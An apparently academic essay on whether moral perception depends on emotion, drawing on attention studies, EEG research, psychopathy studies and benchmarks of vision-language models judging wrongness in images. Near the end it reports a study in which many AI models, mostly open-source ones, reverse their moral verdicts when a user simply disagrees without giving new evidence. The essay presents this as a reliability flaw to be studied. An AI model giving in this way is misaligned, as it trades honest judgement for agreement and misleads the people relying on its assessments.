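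The gossip affected which face people saw at a given moment, but it doesn't follow that the chair-thrower's face looked guilty.

In *Seeing Wrongness*, Toribio (2024) attributes the effect to a general tendency to notice and remember negative information. That tendency would not predict another of Anderson and colleagues' results, that faces paired with positive or negative non-social information did not stay in view as long as faces paired with negative gossip. But the negative gossip included both immoral acts and other bad social behaviour, and the researchers did not report a separate analysis of the immoral acts, so people may have been watching for someone unpleasant rather than someone who had done wrong.

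The other mistake is to confuse seeing something related to morality with seeing it *as* moral. Recognising the word "evil" quickly is a reading skill, because the word itself is not evil. Pictures are closer to real wrongdoing, but someone might sort cruel acts from kind ones just by looking for raised fists.

These mistakes can occur together. Suppose a veteran inspector's eyes go straight to the larger box in the food queue, while a new inspector looks at the labels. The veteran notices something that matters morally, and notices it earlier. We can't infer from either fact whether the handout looks unjust to the veteran or only unequal.

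### Training attention instead of content

Vance and Werner suggest that this trained attention is itself a kind of moral perception. They call the features that make a moral difference in a situation "moral difference-makers". These can include a wince of pain, or a red traffic light when a driver has just hit a pedestrian. Their theory, attentional moral perception, claims that perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to such features, and that changes in what people attend to can change their moral judgements and decisions. Neither claim requires visual experience to represent wrongness, so the objection that wrong acts have no common look does not apply.

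Vance and Werner take their main illustration from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman but isn't paying her much attention. Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable, which matters morally, even though neither John nor Joan has applied a moral theory. Vance and Werner think that trained attention can explain why good people notice such things, recognise that a situation calls for moral thought, and are less often mistaken about whether someone is suffering.

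Garon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes while showing them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet, in a series of pictures. Participants who looked at the faces more often got higher scores for how they justified their decisions. Looking at faces might improve moral thinking, or people who think more carefully about others might also look at them more.

An experiment by Teoh and colleagues gives better evidence that attention is a cause. Participants accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, the amount they looked at first strongly influenced how generous they were. When they had ten seconds, it made no difference. The influence remained in rounds where the researchers chose at random which amount participants had to uncover first, so the order of looking affected the choice and did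 not merely reflect how generous participants already were.

This supports the claim that attention can change moral decisions, but the participants were deciding how to divide money rather than recognising someone else's wrongdoing. In another of the studies, participants had to say which side of a screen contained more dots, and in some rounds they earned more by choosing a particular side whether or not it was correct. When they had this reason to cheat, they looked less at the dots that would have exposed a false answer. Morally relevant information affected their attention, but partly by leading them to look away from it.

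The definition of attentional moral perception does not mention emotion. An inspector without emotions could have learned to look at family sizes and boxes first, just as a mechanic learns where to look for a leak. But Vance and Werner do not claim that attention works this way in practice. They attribute some of the eye movements in moral dilemmas to empathic concern for victims, or to discomfort at having chosen to sacrifice someone. Their account gives defenders of emotion-free perception a mechanism that could operate without emotion, but the evidence that it exists comes from people who had emotions.

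### Whether attention is enough

Hutton accepts that people's attention works roughly as Vance and Werner say, but argues that it can't serve the main purpose philosophers had for moral perception. By attending to the woman with the shopping bags, Joan learns that the woman is uncomfortable, which is a non-moral fact. Except in trivial cases, no moral conclusion seems to follow validly from non-moral facts alone. Joan therefore needs some other way of becoming aware of moral properties before she can conclude from what she has noticed that she ought to offer her seat. If she relies on moral principles for this, perception has not explained where her moral knowledge comes from.

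Some of the relevant facts also can't be perceived. A politician's remark may contain a phrase that sounds harmless but signals racial hostility to certain listeners. You can listen carefully and still miss the insult if you don't know the phrase's history.

Hutton's other objection is that attention cannot explain deep changes of moral view if it only gathers facts to which people apply their existing beliefs. It can then explain how Tolstoy noticed the thump of the heads, but not why he gave up the theory that had allowed the execution.

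Vance and Werner's paper, which came out before Hutton's, partly answers the objection about knowledge. They say that people can detect moral properties indirectly, by attending to the features on which those properties depend. They compare this with the way attention to edges and distances helps us to recognise surfaces. The comparison shows that attending to one thing can help us perceive another. Vision turns information about edges into an experience of a surface, but Vance and Werner don't say what turns Joan's awareness of discomfort into awareness of a moral property, which is what Hutton asks.

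McGrath's earlier idea about training could fill the gap. If training can reliably take an observer from a kick and a whimper to a true moral belief, the observer doesn't need the missing moral premise, because she isn't making an inference. Hutton could fairly ask what made the training reliable, and it may have depended on somebody's emotions.

The objection about conversions is harder to answer. One possible reply is that people hold many moral beliefs besides their official theory, and that attention can change which of them they use. Tolstoy may have believed both in progress and that it is terrible to kill a helpless man, and seeing the execution could have drawn his attention to the second belief. This is a version of Sturgeon's explanation of Fred, and Hutton thinks it is ad hoc to explain away every conversion this way. It does seem ad hoc as a general rule, though it may be true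 of some people. In any case, the objection does not affect everyday recognition.

Hutton also argues that emotion comes first and guides attention. An emotion makes you look harder at its object, and what you then notice can strengthen or weaken the emotion. If a friend insults you, your anger may fix your attention on his face until you spot his wry smile and realise he is teasing. On this view, Joan notices the woman's discomfort because she has already begun to feel something for her.

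But Hutton adds in a note that even the first faint emotion must depend on some monitoring of the surroundings for things that might be important. This monitoring happens before attention and, if it is to explain the emotion, before the emotion too, so something other than emotion does the initial sorting. The sorting may rely only on crude signs, such as a raised voice, so Hutton can still say that emotion is the first *moral* response. It is less clear that every shift of attention to a morally relevant feature has to begin with an emotion.

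Drawing on the philosopher Jessie Munton, Toribio suggests that attention also depends on a "salience structure", a pattern in which some information is easier for a person to access than other information. In a prejudiced person, information is organised too much around categories like race. Such a person may sincerely believe in equality and still compliment a colleague on her good English because she is foreign, without noticing anything wrong with the remark. In a virtuous person, information is organised around moral categories, so wrongs are easier to notice. Beliefs and past experience could create such a structure without an emotion at the time. But a lifetime of emotional experience could also shape it, since people tend to remember emotional events better.

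Even an observer whose attention was perfectly trained and not driven by emotion would not refute the identity claim, because on Vance and Werner's account that observer need only be aware of the features that make an act wrong.

### Fast feelings

Even if people can recognise a wrong in a fraction of a second, that speed does not show that emotion is absent, because affective responses are fast too. Someone who jumps back from a snake may be afraid before having any considered thought about it, and in the masked-picture experiments described earlier, people had bodily reactions to images they never consciously saw.

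Recordings of the brain's electrical activity illustrate the difficulty. One common signal, the P200, peaks about 200 milliseconds after a word or picture appears. *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* describes an earlier study in which more unpleasant moral dilemmas produced a larger P200, and its size correlated with how unpleasant participants found the decision. The researchers took it to reflect an early affective stage. *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* explains that researchers have interpreted such early signals as initial affective reactions and attention monitoring, and later ones as slower evaluation. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* also found a larger P200 for morally charged words but attributed it to attention, an interpretation that the signal's timing also fits.

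The same goes for longer sequences. *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation* (2024) recorded the brain activity of 66 adults while they observed scenarios involving harm, and described a progression from empathy for pain to thinking about other people's minds. If that is right, an early response to wrongdoing may itself be a feeling for the victim.

Among recent studies, *Automatic detection of moral information* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating affect from rapid moral processing. The researchers recorded brain activity in 20 people who saw pictures for 300 milliseconds each. Twelve pictures showed moral acts and twelve showed immoral ones, all involving caring for or harming others. Participants did two tasks, neither of which required a moral judgement. In half the experiment, they watched a small cross in the middle of the screen and pressed a button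 when it changed, so the pictures were only a background. In the other half, they looked out for pictures of a house or a forest.

The brain responds differently to something that breaks a pattern, so the researchers varied which pictures were rare. In some runs most pictures were moral and a few were immoral, and in others most were immoral and a few were moral. This let the researchers compare the response to the same pictures when they were rare and when they were common. Rare immoral pictures produced an early response, whether or not participants were attending to them, while rare moral pictures produced only a later one.

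Sun and colleagues also checked whether the pictures differed in emotional arousal. Before the experiment, 30 other people rated them for arousal from 1 to 9. The immoral pictures averaged 6.32 and the moral ones 5.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. But arousal ratings measure how stirring a picture is, not whether it feels good or bad. A rescue and a beating can be equally stirring, though only the beating is likely to be unpleasant. The early response could therefore be a brief feeling of aversion.

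It could also be a response to harm. The same raters gave the immoral pictures an average of 7.03 for harm and the moral ones 1.41, so the experiment cannot separate a response to immorality from a response to harm. Comparing each picture with itself rules out some simple visual explanations, but the immoral pictures may still have shared some visible sign, such as a threatening posture, that broke the pattern.

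### An experiment that would separate them

To test whether fast moral judgement depends on affect, researchers would need a set of pictures in which wrongness varies independently of unpleasantness and harm. A man kicking a dog is wrong and unpleasant to look at, while a vet stitching a dog's wound is unpleasant but not wrong. A smiling woman slipping a wallet out of a friend's bag is doing something wrong, though the scene looks cheerful. If she is handing the wallet back, the scene is cheerful and nothing is wrong. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, a collection designed for studying moral and affective responses, could supply some of the pictures, and the researchers could stage the rest.

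Participants would see each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a masking image, and say whether anyone was doing wrong. The researchers would record brain activity and the small facial movements that go with displeasure. Sweating would be less useful for timing, because it takes a second or more to show. If the participants judged both the vet and the thief correctly, they could not simply be condemning whatever felt unpleasant.

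That would still leave open whether they needed a more specific feeling, such as indignation at the thief. So the researchers would also have to reduce affect in some participants and see whether accuracy fell. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* describes a randomised, double-blind drug experiment that could serve as a model, in which participants judged how immoral, harmful and disgusting everyday acts were. The account divides affect into bodily arousal, or gut feelings, and appraisals directed at the act, such as finding it disgusting. A drug that calms the body may leave people just as repelled by what they see, so researchers who measured only heart rate could wrongly conclude that a participant felt nothing.

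If the drug reduced both arousal and aversion, and people still judged all four kinds of picture accurately after a glimpse, fast moral judgement would not need affect at the moment of judging. If their accuracy fell, the researchers would have to check that the drug had not made them sleepy or inattentive. They could ask some participants an equally hard non-moral question about the same pictures, such as who was touching the bag.

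If the unfeeling participants did well, that would still only be evidence about their judgement. To test perception, the researchers could look for an after-effect. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. Hutton notes that philosophers use such effects as evidence that perception represents other high-level properties, but wrote in 2023 that nobody had produced such evidence for moral ones. Participants might look at a long series of unjust handouts in one part of the screen and then see a borderline case. If the case looked fairer to them there but not elsewhere on the screen, relaxed standards alone would be hard to accept as the explanation. The researchers would also have to vary injustice separately from inequality, because otherwise participants might have adapted only to the sizes of the boxes.

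If people showed an after-effect of injustice while the drug was suppressing their feelings, that would be strong evidence against the identity and dependence claims, but not against the developmental claim.

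## What people with reduced emotion can and cannot judge

Some people live with reduced emotion for decades because of psychopathy or brain damage. Hutton predicts from clinical work with them that Barney, who lacks emotional empathy, would keep his old view of slavery. Werner's contrast argument rests on the assumption that such people have to work out what others see at once. Defenders of emotion-free perception can point out that many people with psychopathy answer moral questions much as everyone else does.

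Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, dishonesty, superficial charm and poor impulse control. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, using interviews and records to score 20 traits and behaviours from 0 to 2 each. The usual threshold for a diagnosis is 25 or 30 points out of 40.

### Hitting and talking in class

In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave psychopathic offenders a test designed for children. It compares moral transgressions, which damage other people's rights or welfare, with conventional ones, which only break a social custom. Hitting someone is a moral transgression and talking in class is a conventional one. Children distinguish the two from the age of 39 months. Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that they think talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but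 hitting would not.

Blair's psychopathic offenders tended not to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, which he attributed to a lack of empathy. If a victim's suffering means nothing to you, hitting someone may seem wrong only because there is a rule against it, as there is against parking on a double yellow line.

The sample was small, and the offenders made the opposite mistake to the one this explanation predicts. They treated every rule as a moral one, saying that conventional transgressions would be wrong even if an authority allowed them. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, add that juvenile psychopaths tend to judge most transgressions permissible. They say it is unclear why reduced emotion would make adults strict and adolescents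 lenient.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half. The task was designed to remove the incentive to look reformed. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their performance.

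However, the total score counts impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour as well as emotional traits. The part of the checklist that covers emotional traits did predict worse performance. This result is only a correlation, but it matters more for the dispute over emotion than the total score does. Another study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, likewise found no meaningful link between total scores and moral decisions, but it did find links with separate groups of traits, some of them in opposite directions. Total scores can therefore hide an effect of reduced emotion.

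### Trolleys and crying babies

Most later research uses dilemmas in which you can save several people by harming one. Researchers call a dilemma personal if you would have to harm the victim physically, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and impersonal if you would only have to flip a switch. Personal harm upsets most people more than impersonal harm, so someone with reduced emotion might be more willing to approve of it.

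Cima and colleagues gave 21 of these dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. The psychopaths' emotions seemed to be reduced, because their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly in a standard stress test, while those of the other two groups did. Yet all three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, with no significant difference between the groups on either kind. The groups also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care about it.

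With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In eight of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved of it more often on average than the comparison groups, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. The researchers also began their questions with "Would you", which asks about choice, and someone might admit that they would push the man while thinking it wrong.

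*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) reports a similar result from a larger body of data, combining 27 samples with 4,376 participants in all. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about two per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for tests of how people justify moral decisions. The overall correlation may be an overestimate, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The analysis did not include Blair's kind of test, but Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) also noted that studies of explicit moral judgement had not found consistent deficits in psychopaths.

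Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of unusual judgement. It is unusual, but a utilitarian would call it correct. A high score on these dilemmas may show that someone weighs harm differently from most people, not that they cannot recognise wrongness.

In a separate analysis of 4,294 people, those with more psychopathic traits said that harm (correlation −0.26) and fairness (−0.17) mattered less to their moral judgements. We would expect this if they care less, and it doesn't show that they fail to recognise harm or unfairness.

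### Emotion lost in adulthood

People with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, often have trouble with social emotions such as empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Cima and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Michael Koenigs and others gave such patients the same kind of dilemmas. The patients answered most of them normally, but they were more likely than other people to approve of personal harm when it would greatly benefit others.

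This is probably the best clinical evidence for Hutton's prediction about Barney. Before he watched "Roots", Fred also thought that a large enough benefit could justify terrible treatment of a few people. If most people reject this idea because the treatment horrifies them, someone who feels no horror should go on accepting it, as the patients did. However, the result concerns only a narrow class of cases. The patients did not seem to need normal emotions to see that harming someone was wrong when it would not benefit others.

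Cima and colleagues suggest that emotion might work like a volume control. On this view, some other process produces the judgment that pushing the man off the footbridge is bad, and emotion adjusts how bad it seems. The patients would agree with everyone else that pushing him is bad, but it would seem less bad to them, so the benefits could outweigh it more easily. This would explain why their judgments differ from other people's only when there is something to weigh the harm against. It would also mean that Barney could recognise the wrongs of slavery but give them too little weight.

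The psychopaths in Cima and colleagues' study did not clearly share the patients' pattern, even though both groups have flat emotional responses. Psychopaths may keep some emotions that the patients have lost, or 14 people may have been too few for the pattern to show.

### How much emotion is missing

These comparisons assume that people with psychopathy have much less empathy than others, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Campos, Pasion and colleagues, in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, analysed 477 records with 142,692 participants. People who scored higher in psychopathy were 0.40 standard deviations lower in affective empathy (the tendency to share other people's feelings) and only 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy (the ability to work out what others feel). Barney has no affective empathy, but the average person in the high-psychopathy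 group would have more of it than about a third of the comparison group, if scores are normally distributed.

A 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues raises doubts about whether there is any deficit. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, the review included only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist, and covered 66 of them with 5,711 participants in total. Of the 1,672 results, 89 per cent showed no statistically significant difference in empathy. This share was even higher in the larger and more sensitive studies than in the weaker ones.

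Counting results does not show how large a difference is, and many studies may have been too small to detect a modest one. If there were no difference, about five per cent of results should be significant by chance. The reviewers found almost eleven per cent, and they suspect that flexible methods of analysis produced many of the extra significant results. The studies also relied heavily on questionnaires about people's own empathy, and the answers may be unreliable because dishonesty is one of the defining traits of psychopathy.

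If the reviewers are right, we can learn little about moral judgement without empathy from studies of psychopathy. Hutton and Werner could not cite psychopaths as real versions of their characters. Nor could their critics use psychopaths' normal moral judgements as evidence that such judgements don't require emotion, because the psychopaths might have had normal emotions. If Campos and colleagues are right, the emotion psychopaths retain might be enough for ordinary judgements. Cima and colleagues accept that the psychopaths they studied may have kept enough emotion, or the right kind, to answer normally.

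People with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying their own feelings, are a poor substitute for people without emotion. A woman with alexithymia might tense up with anger when she sees someone kick a dog, then report that she felt nothing in particular. Her judgment that the kick was wrong could still rest on that anger, just as Mr Jaded's judgments might rest on emotions he can't detect.

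### Knowing what other people call wrong

Even a psychopath with no empathy could get the right answers by learning what other people say. Levy thinks this is what happened in the study by Aharoni and colleagues. Blair had asked offenders for their own opinion of each act, but the offenders in this study knew that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, so they could answer by predicting how most people would sort them. An anthropologist can do the same for a culture whose morality she rejects. This strategy would explain why intelligence helped so much, since intelligent people are better at spotting patterns in how others use words. Levy suggests that offenders fell back on their own judgement when they couldn't find a pattern, and that their emotional deficits made them less accurate in those cases.

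Levy concludes that psychopaths may not believe the moral claims they endorse, at least when the wrongness depends on someone's distress. This conclusion goes beyond the results, because an offender who can predict other people's verdicts may also agree with them. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a better way to separate prediction from agreement. Researchers asked American online workers either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. The answers suggested that people with more psychopathic traits have somewhat different personal standards and a somewhat different understanding of society's.

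Learned rules less easily explain how the psychopaths in Cima and colleagues' study handled unfamiliar problems. In one type of dilemma, people are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if anyone makes a noise, and a baby starts to cry. Few people are taught a rule about whether to smother the baby, yet the psychopaths' answers to such dilemmas did not differ significantly from other people's. Hutton's clinical evidence was supposed to show that people without emotional empathy struggle when they have no rule to apply. Either these men had more empathy than Barney, or they could extend what they had learned to new cases without emotional empathy.

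Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, uses an analogy to show what might still be missing. Some people with brain damage can't see a painting of a bowl of fruit as a picture of anything. In principle, such a person could work out what it depicts by measuring the lines on the canvas and consulting an enormous rule book that lists the shapes of familiar objects. They would get the right answer but still see only lines and colours.

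Denham adopts the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that we perceive moral qualities by responding to particular people with compassion. Someone who lacked that response could still consult moral rules. Denham's example is Dan, a popular media figure who was good at sounding caring. When his best friend died of leukaemia, he noticed at the funeral that he felt nothing. Denham repeats the remark that people like Dan have learned moral language without the feelings that normally go with it.

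The analogy shows that someone can judge correctly without perceiving, but it doesn't show that this happens in psychopathy. Dan felt no grief, but we don't know whether he would have had to consult a rule to notice that someone was treating a mourner cruelly. He might have seen the cruelty as quickly as anyone and not cared.

### Stories leave nothing to see

The moral tests described above all put the situation into words. A written dilemma states that a man is on the footbridge, that the trolley will kill five people, and that pushing him will save them, so the reader doesn't have to notice any of this. Someone who gives perfect answers might therefore miss a real case of bullying that someone who gives strange answers to trolley problems would spot first.

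Many studies in Larsen and colleagues' review showed people pictures or videos of faces and asked which emotion each face expressed. This tests whether they can recognise fear or distress, which are among the base properties that make acts wrong. The studies mostly found no impairment in psychopaths, which suggests that psychopaths can often see what they need to see to judge that an act is cruel, although the tests did not ask whether anyone had done wrong. Väyrynen's Alex, who feels nothing for the burning cat, seems realistic in still being able to tell that it is in distress.

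The wording of the stories may also matter. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test how people apply abstract principles and reveal little about how they judge acts that cause distress. When the study separated judgements about physical harm from judgements about emotional distress in samples from the general public, it did find an effect of psychopathy. Normal answers about trolleys are therefore weaker evidence that someone would react normally to a frightened child. The finding is still about judgement and doesn't show whether the scene looks different to people with psychopathic traits.

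Researchers could study perception by briefly showing people with psychopathy the pictures from the previous section, such as the vet stitching a dog's wound and the cheerful woman stealing a wallet. They would need to group participants by their emotional traits, not their total psychopathy scores. If the least empathetic participants picked out the thief after a glimpse as accurately as everyone else, it would be hard to believe they were consulting anything like Denham's rule book, though they might still be making practised judgements of the kind Väyrynen describes.

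If people with reduced emotion were worse at noticing a theft, researchers would have to find out where they had looked. A man who doesn't care about victims may not bother to look at their faces. His mistakes would then come from inattention, and telling him where to look might correct them. If he saw the hand, the wallet and the friend's turned back and still missed the theft, that would be better evidence that he lacked an ability others have.

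### What becomes of Barney and Pathos

Barney's case requires a prediction about whether he would give up a considered moral theory, which none of these studies tested. The results from brain-damaged patients make the prediction more plausible, because these patients were more willing to accept serious harm for the sake of a benefit. The psychopathy results weaken it, because large reviews find only small differences in moral judgement. Hutton could reply that slightly reduced empathy should make only a slight difference, and that Barney would differ much more because he has no empathy. That may be true, but we can't infer it from a correlation of 0.14.

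The evidence supports Werner's contrast between Norma and Pathos even less, because that contrast is about their *perceptual* experiences. If Pathos gives the same verdict as Norma about a written story, he may have reasoned from a rule, made a quick practised judgement, or seen the wrongness without being upset by it, and we can't determine which from his accuracy alone. Measuring how long he takes and whether a second task slows him down would help, since it should slow him down if he is working the answer out step by step. Pathos may also be a poor guide to what real people with psychopathy experience, because Werner stipulates that he completely lacks empathy.

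The same uncertainty limits what Werner's opponents can claim. A psychopathic offender who correctly says that burning a cat is wrong may be working this out the way Alex does, so he is not a clear counterexample to the identity claim or the dependence claim.

### Growing up with little emotion

Psychopathy is a better test of the developmental claim than brain damage in adulthood. In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair traces psychopathy to early dysfunction of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and other emotional learning. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* argues that a child learns that hitting is bad by connecting the thought of hitting with something unpleasant, such as the victim's distress. A child who finds other people's distress less unpleasant should have more trouble learning this.

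If so, it is surprising that psychopathic adults do as well as they do. Perhaps they learned which acts are wrong from parents, teachers and the police. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* notes that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with these traits. People with these traits may slowly catch up in some other way, or adults may only be better at giving acceptable answers. The evidence on age is also limited and inconsistent. In the two adolescent samples in Marshall and colleagues' analysis, teenagers with stronger psychopathic traits gave *less* unusual answers, the opposite of the adult pattern.

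Emotion could shape moral learning even if it has little influence on each verdict. The lecture notes *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?* cite evidence that changing how people feel while they judge an act changes the judgement very little, and propose that feelings instead shape people's moral views over many years. They compare this with how people form a rough theory of motion from years of watching objects fly through the air. A passing change in how one throw looks would do little to change that theory.

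Most of the evidence for the small effect concerns feelings unrelated to the act, such as disgust at something else in the room. Removing someone's horror at a beating might make a bigger difference. Still, the proposal fits the brain-damaged patients fairly well, since they kept most of their old judgements after their emotions faded.

People with psychopathy have not grown up without emotion. They get angry and bored, they enjoy things, and most of them probably feel some discomfort at other people's pain. A defender of the developmental claim can say that this was enough to learn from. An opponent can answer that if so little is enough, the claim no longer explains why moral perception should need emotions like pity and indignation. It might be enough to dislike being hit and to recognise the same dislike in someone else. The studies can't settle this, because even the people with the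 highest psychopathy scores could learn from their own pain, and grew up among others who told them which acts were wrong.

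## Whether AI perception could meet the conditions

A computer system that has never felt anything would be a cleaner test case for moral perception without emotion than any human. The most likely candidates are vision-language models, AI systems that take in pictures and text and reply in words. Typically, one part of the model divides a picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model then processes these numbers along with the user's question and produces an answer piece by piece.

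Suppose you show such a model a photograph of Audi's food queue, in which the smallest family gets the largest box, and ask whether anyone is acting wrongly. If it answers that the distributor is being unfair, it is right. Whether it has perceived the injustice depends on what moral perception requires, and the accounts that don't require emotion disagree about that.

### What each account requires

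The table compares Audi's integration theory, the contentful account (on which experience itself represents wrongness), Vance and Werner's attentional account, and McGrath's view that seeing can lead to moral knowledge through a reliable process. Werner thinks humans need emotion for contentful moral perception, but that claim is not part of the contentful account itself.

| Condition | Integration theory | Contentful account | Attentional account | Reliable process |
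|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory contact with the base properties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Background understanding | Yes, though it can be simple | Only as information in the perceptual system | Only as trained attention | Only as training |
| Sensitivity to what makes the act wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or to dependable signs of it |
| Response not based on premises | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
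| Reliability | For knowledge | For knowledge | A tendency is enough | Yes |
| Felt sense of the act's moral character | Yes | No, but the experience must be conscious | No | No |

### Knowledge without a felt sense

McGrath describes the reliable process in a footnote. Suppose you see a colleague berating a student and immediately judge that it was cruel. Some process in you takes you from your visual experience of the event to the judgement. A visual experience is not a belief, so you have not reasoned from one belief to another. The transition may be sub-personal, meaning that it happens inside you but is not something you do, like the processing that lets you recognise a friend's face. If the process is reliable, your judgement counts as knowledge. This requires neither moral content in the visual experience nor affect.

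An AI model could have a reliable process of this kind whether or not it is conscious. But McGrath's process starts from a visual *experience*, which a system without consciousness doesn't have. Such a system fits her account only if information about the picture can stand in for an experience of it. That seems a reasonable extension, because the transition is non-inferential in virtue of not starting from a belief, and the numbers that encode a picture are not a belief either.

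Some philosophers will reply that only a conscious experience can directly justify a belief. A smoke detector is reliable, but nobody thinks it knows that the kitchen is on fire. Unlike a smoke detector, the model can withdraw its verdict if you tell it that the small family is also collecting for a sick neighbour. Whether that is enough for knowledge is a general question that would also arise if the model were identifying pine trees.

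The model would still lack moral experience in McGrath's sense. She distinguishes the experience you can list on a résumé, such as years of babysitting, from impressions, which are experiences that present the world as a certain way. Particle physicists have plenty of experience doing physics without having any impressions of particles. Training might similarly make a model an expert on unfair handouts without giving it any impressions of them.

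Audi's condition is stricter than the phrase "felt sense of injustice" suggests, because he holds that every kind of perception has "some appearance in consciousness". On his view, a system without consciousness doesn't perceive the boxes, let alone the injustice. He describes perception as partly receiving and processing information, and he allows that the processing can be unconscious. The model can receive and process information, but Audi also requires the result to reach consciousness.

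We could learn only a limited amount about emotion from an unconscious model, because the identity claim and the dependence claim are about perceptual *awareness* of value. If awareness requires consciousness, someone who thinks all such awareness consists of emotion can accept that an unconscious model detects injustice perfectly but deny that it is aware of injustice. The model is a counterexample only if a system can be aware of something without being conscious. A conscious model would remove this difficulty, but we couldn't establish that it was conscious just by asking it, since language models learn from human writing how people describe their feelings.

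### A model at the food queue

The model can have sensory contact with the base properties. Light from the boxes and the families reaches a camera, and the resulting file determines the numbers that the model processes. But the model may hardly use the picture. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* that most test pictures conform to common sense, so a model can do well by relying on which things usually appear together. They built a test from pictures that violate expectations. Aid workers who hand out food are usually doing good, so a model that relied on this association would approve of the handout without comparing the boxes.

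Training on huge amounts of text gives the model plenty of information about food aid, families and fair shares. Some people would deny that this amounts to understanding, but Audi allows the understanding to be quite unsophisticated. The verdict depends on the model using the information correctly, for example by treating the neighbour as relevant and the colour of the boxes as irrelevant.

It is harder to show that the model responds to what makes the handout wrong. Perhaps the families with small boxes are scowling, and the model has learned that scowls go with unfairness. McGrath mentions Peter Railton's view that social unrest is evidence that a society is unjust. A scowl can be evidence in the same way, but a model that relied on it would miss any injustice the victims hadn't noticed.

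One way to check is to look at which parts of the picture the model relies on. *VIGOR* (2026) compares these parts with areas that people have marked as relevant, to catch models that answer correctly for the wrong visual reasons. It mainly uses maps of the model's attention, which its documentation calls imperfect proxies for what causes the answer. Editing the picture is a more direct check. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits out something that a model cites in its explanation, such as a pedestrian on a crossing, then repeats the question to see whether the answer and the explanation change as they should. In the food queue example, researchers could swap the boxes.

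### Moral verdicts from pictures

*M³oralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first moral tests for vision-language models. Its pictures are AI-generated, so even a model that judges the pictured acts well is not in contact with a real wrong.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MORALISE*, used real images from sites such as Pinterest and Reddit, each with a line of text. The 2,481 pairs cover 13 moral topics, including fairness, harm and loyalty. The researchers accepted a label if at least 83 per cent of the annotators agreed on it, and sent the other cases to two senior experts. They then tested 19 models. One task was to say whether the behaviour was morally wrong, and another was to name the norm that it violated. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

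| Model | Correct verdict | Correct norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.55 | 67.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 89.35 | 31.19 |
| o4-mini | 89.04 | 72.77 |
| GPT-4o | 87.01 | 66.83 |
| LLaVA 7B | 65.33 | 15.81 |

The Qwen model gives nearly the same share of correct verdicts as the best model but usually fails to name the norm. It may be responding to something other than what makes the acts wrong, or it may only have trouble choosing from a list of 13 definitions. Audi would not count the second problem as evidence against the model's moral perception, since he doesn't require a perceiver to have the concept of injustice.

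The verdict scores also overstate how well models judge from sight. The models did worse, and varied more, on pairs where only the image showed the moral wrong than on pairs where the text described it.

In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models 1,264 of the MORALISE images without captions, along with 600 generated images from the successor to Yan and colleagues' test, and asked for a one-letter verdict on each. Then they disagreed with the verdict, without offering any new evidence, and asked again. On the real images, GPT-4o reversed 2.5 per cent of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.6 per cent, but the open-source models reversed a third of theirs on average. The disagreement improved several models' accuracy on the generated images, yet most models still got fewer than half of them right, which is worse than chance because half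 of these images showed something wrong. Some of the images may not make clear what is happening, and answers that committed to neither verdict may also have lowered the scores.

Reversing a verdict under pressure makes a model's verdicts less reliable, and reliability is a condition of knowledge on both Audi's and McGrath's accounts. It doesn't show that the model perceived nothing, since people sometimes give in to a confident friend even when what they are judging still looks the same to them.

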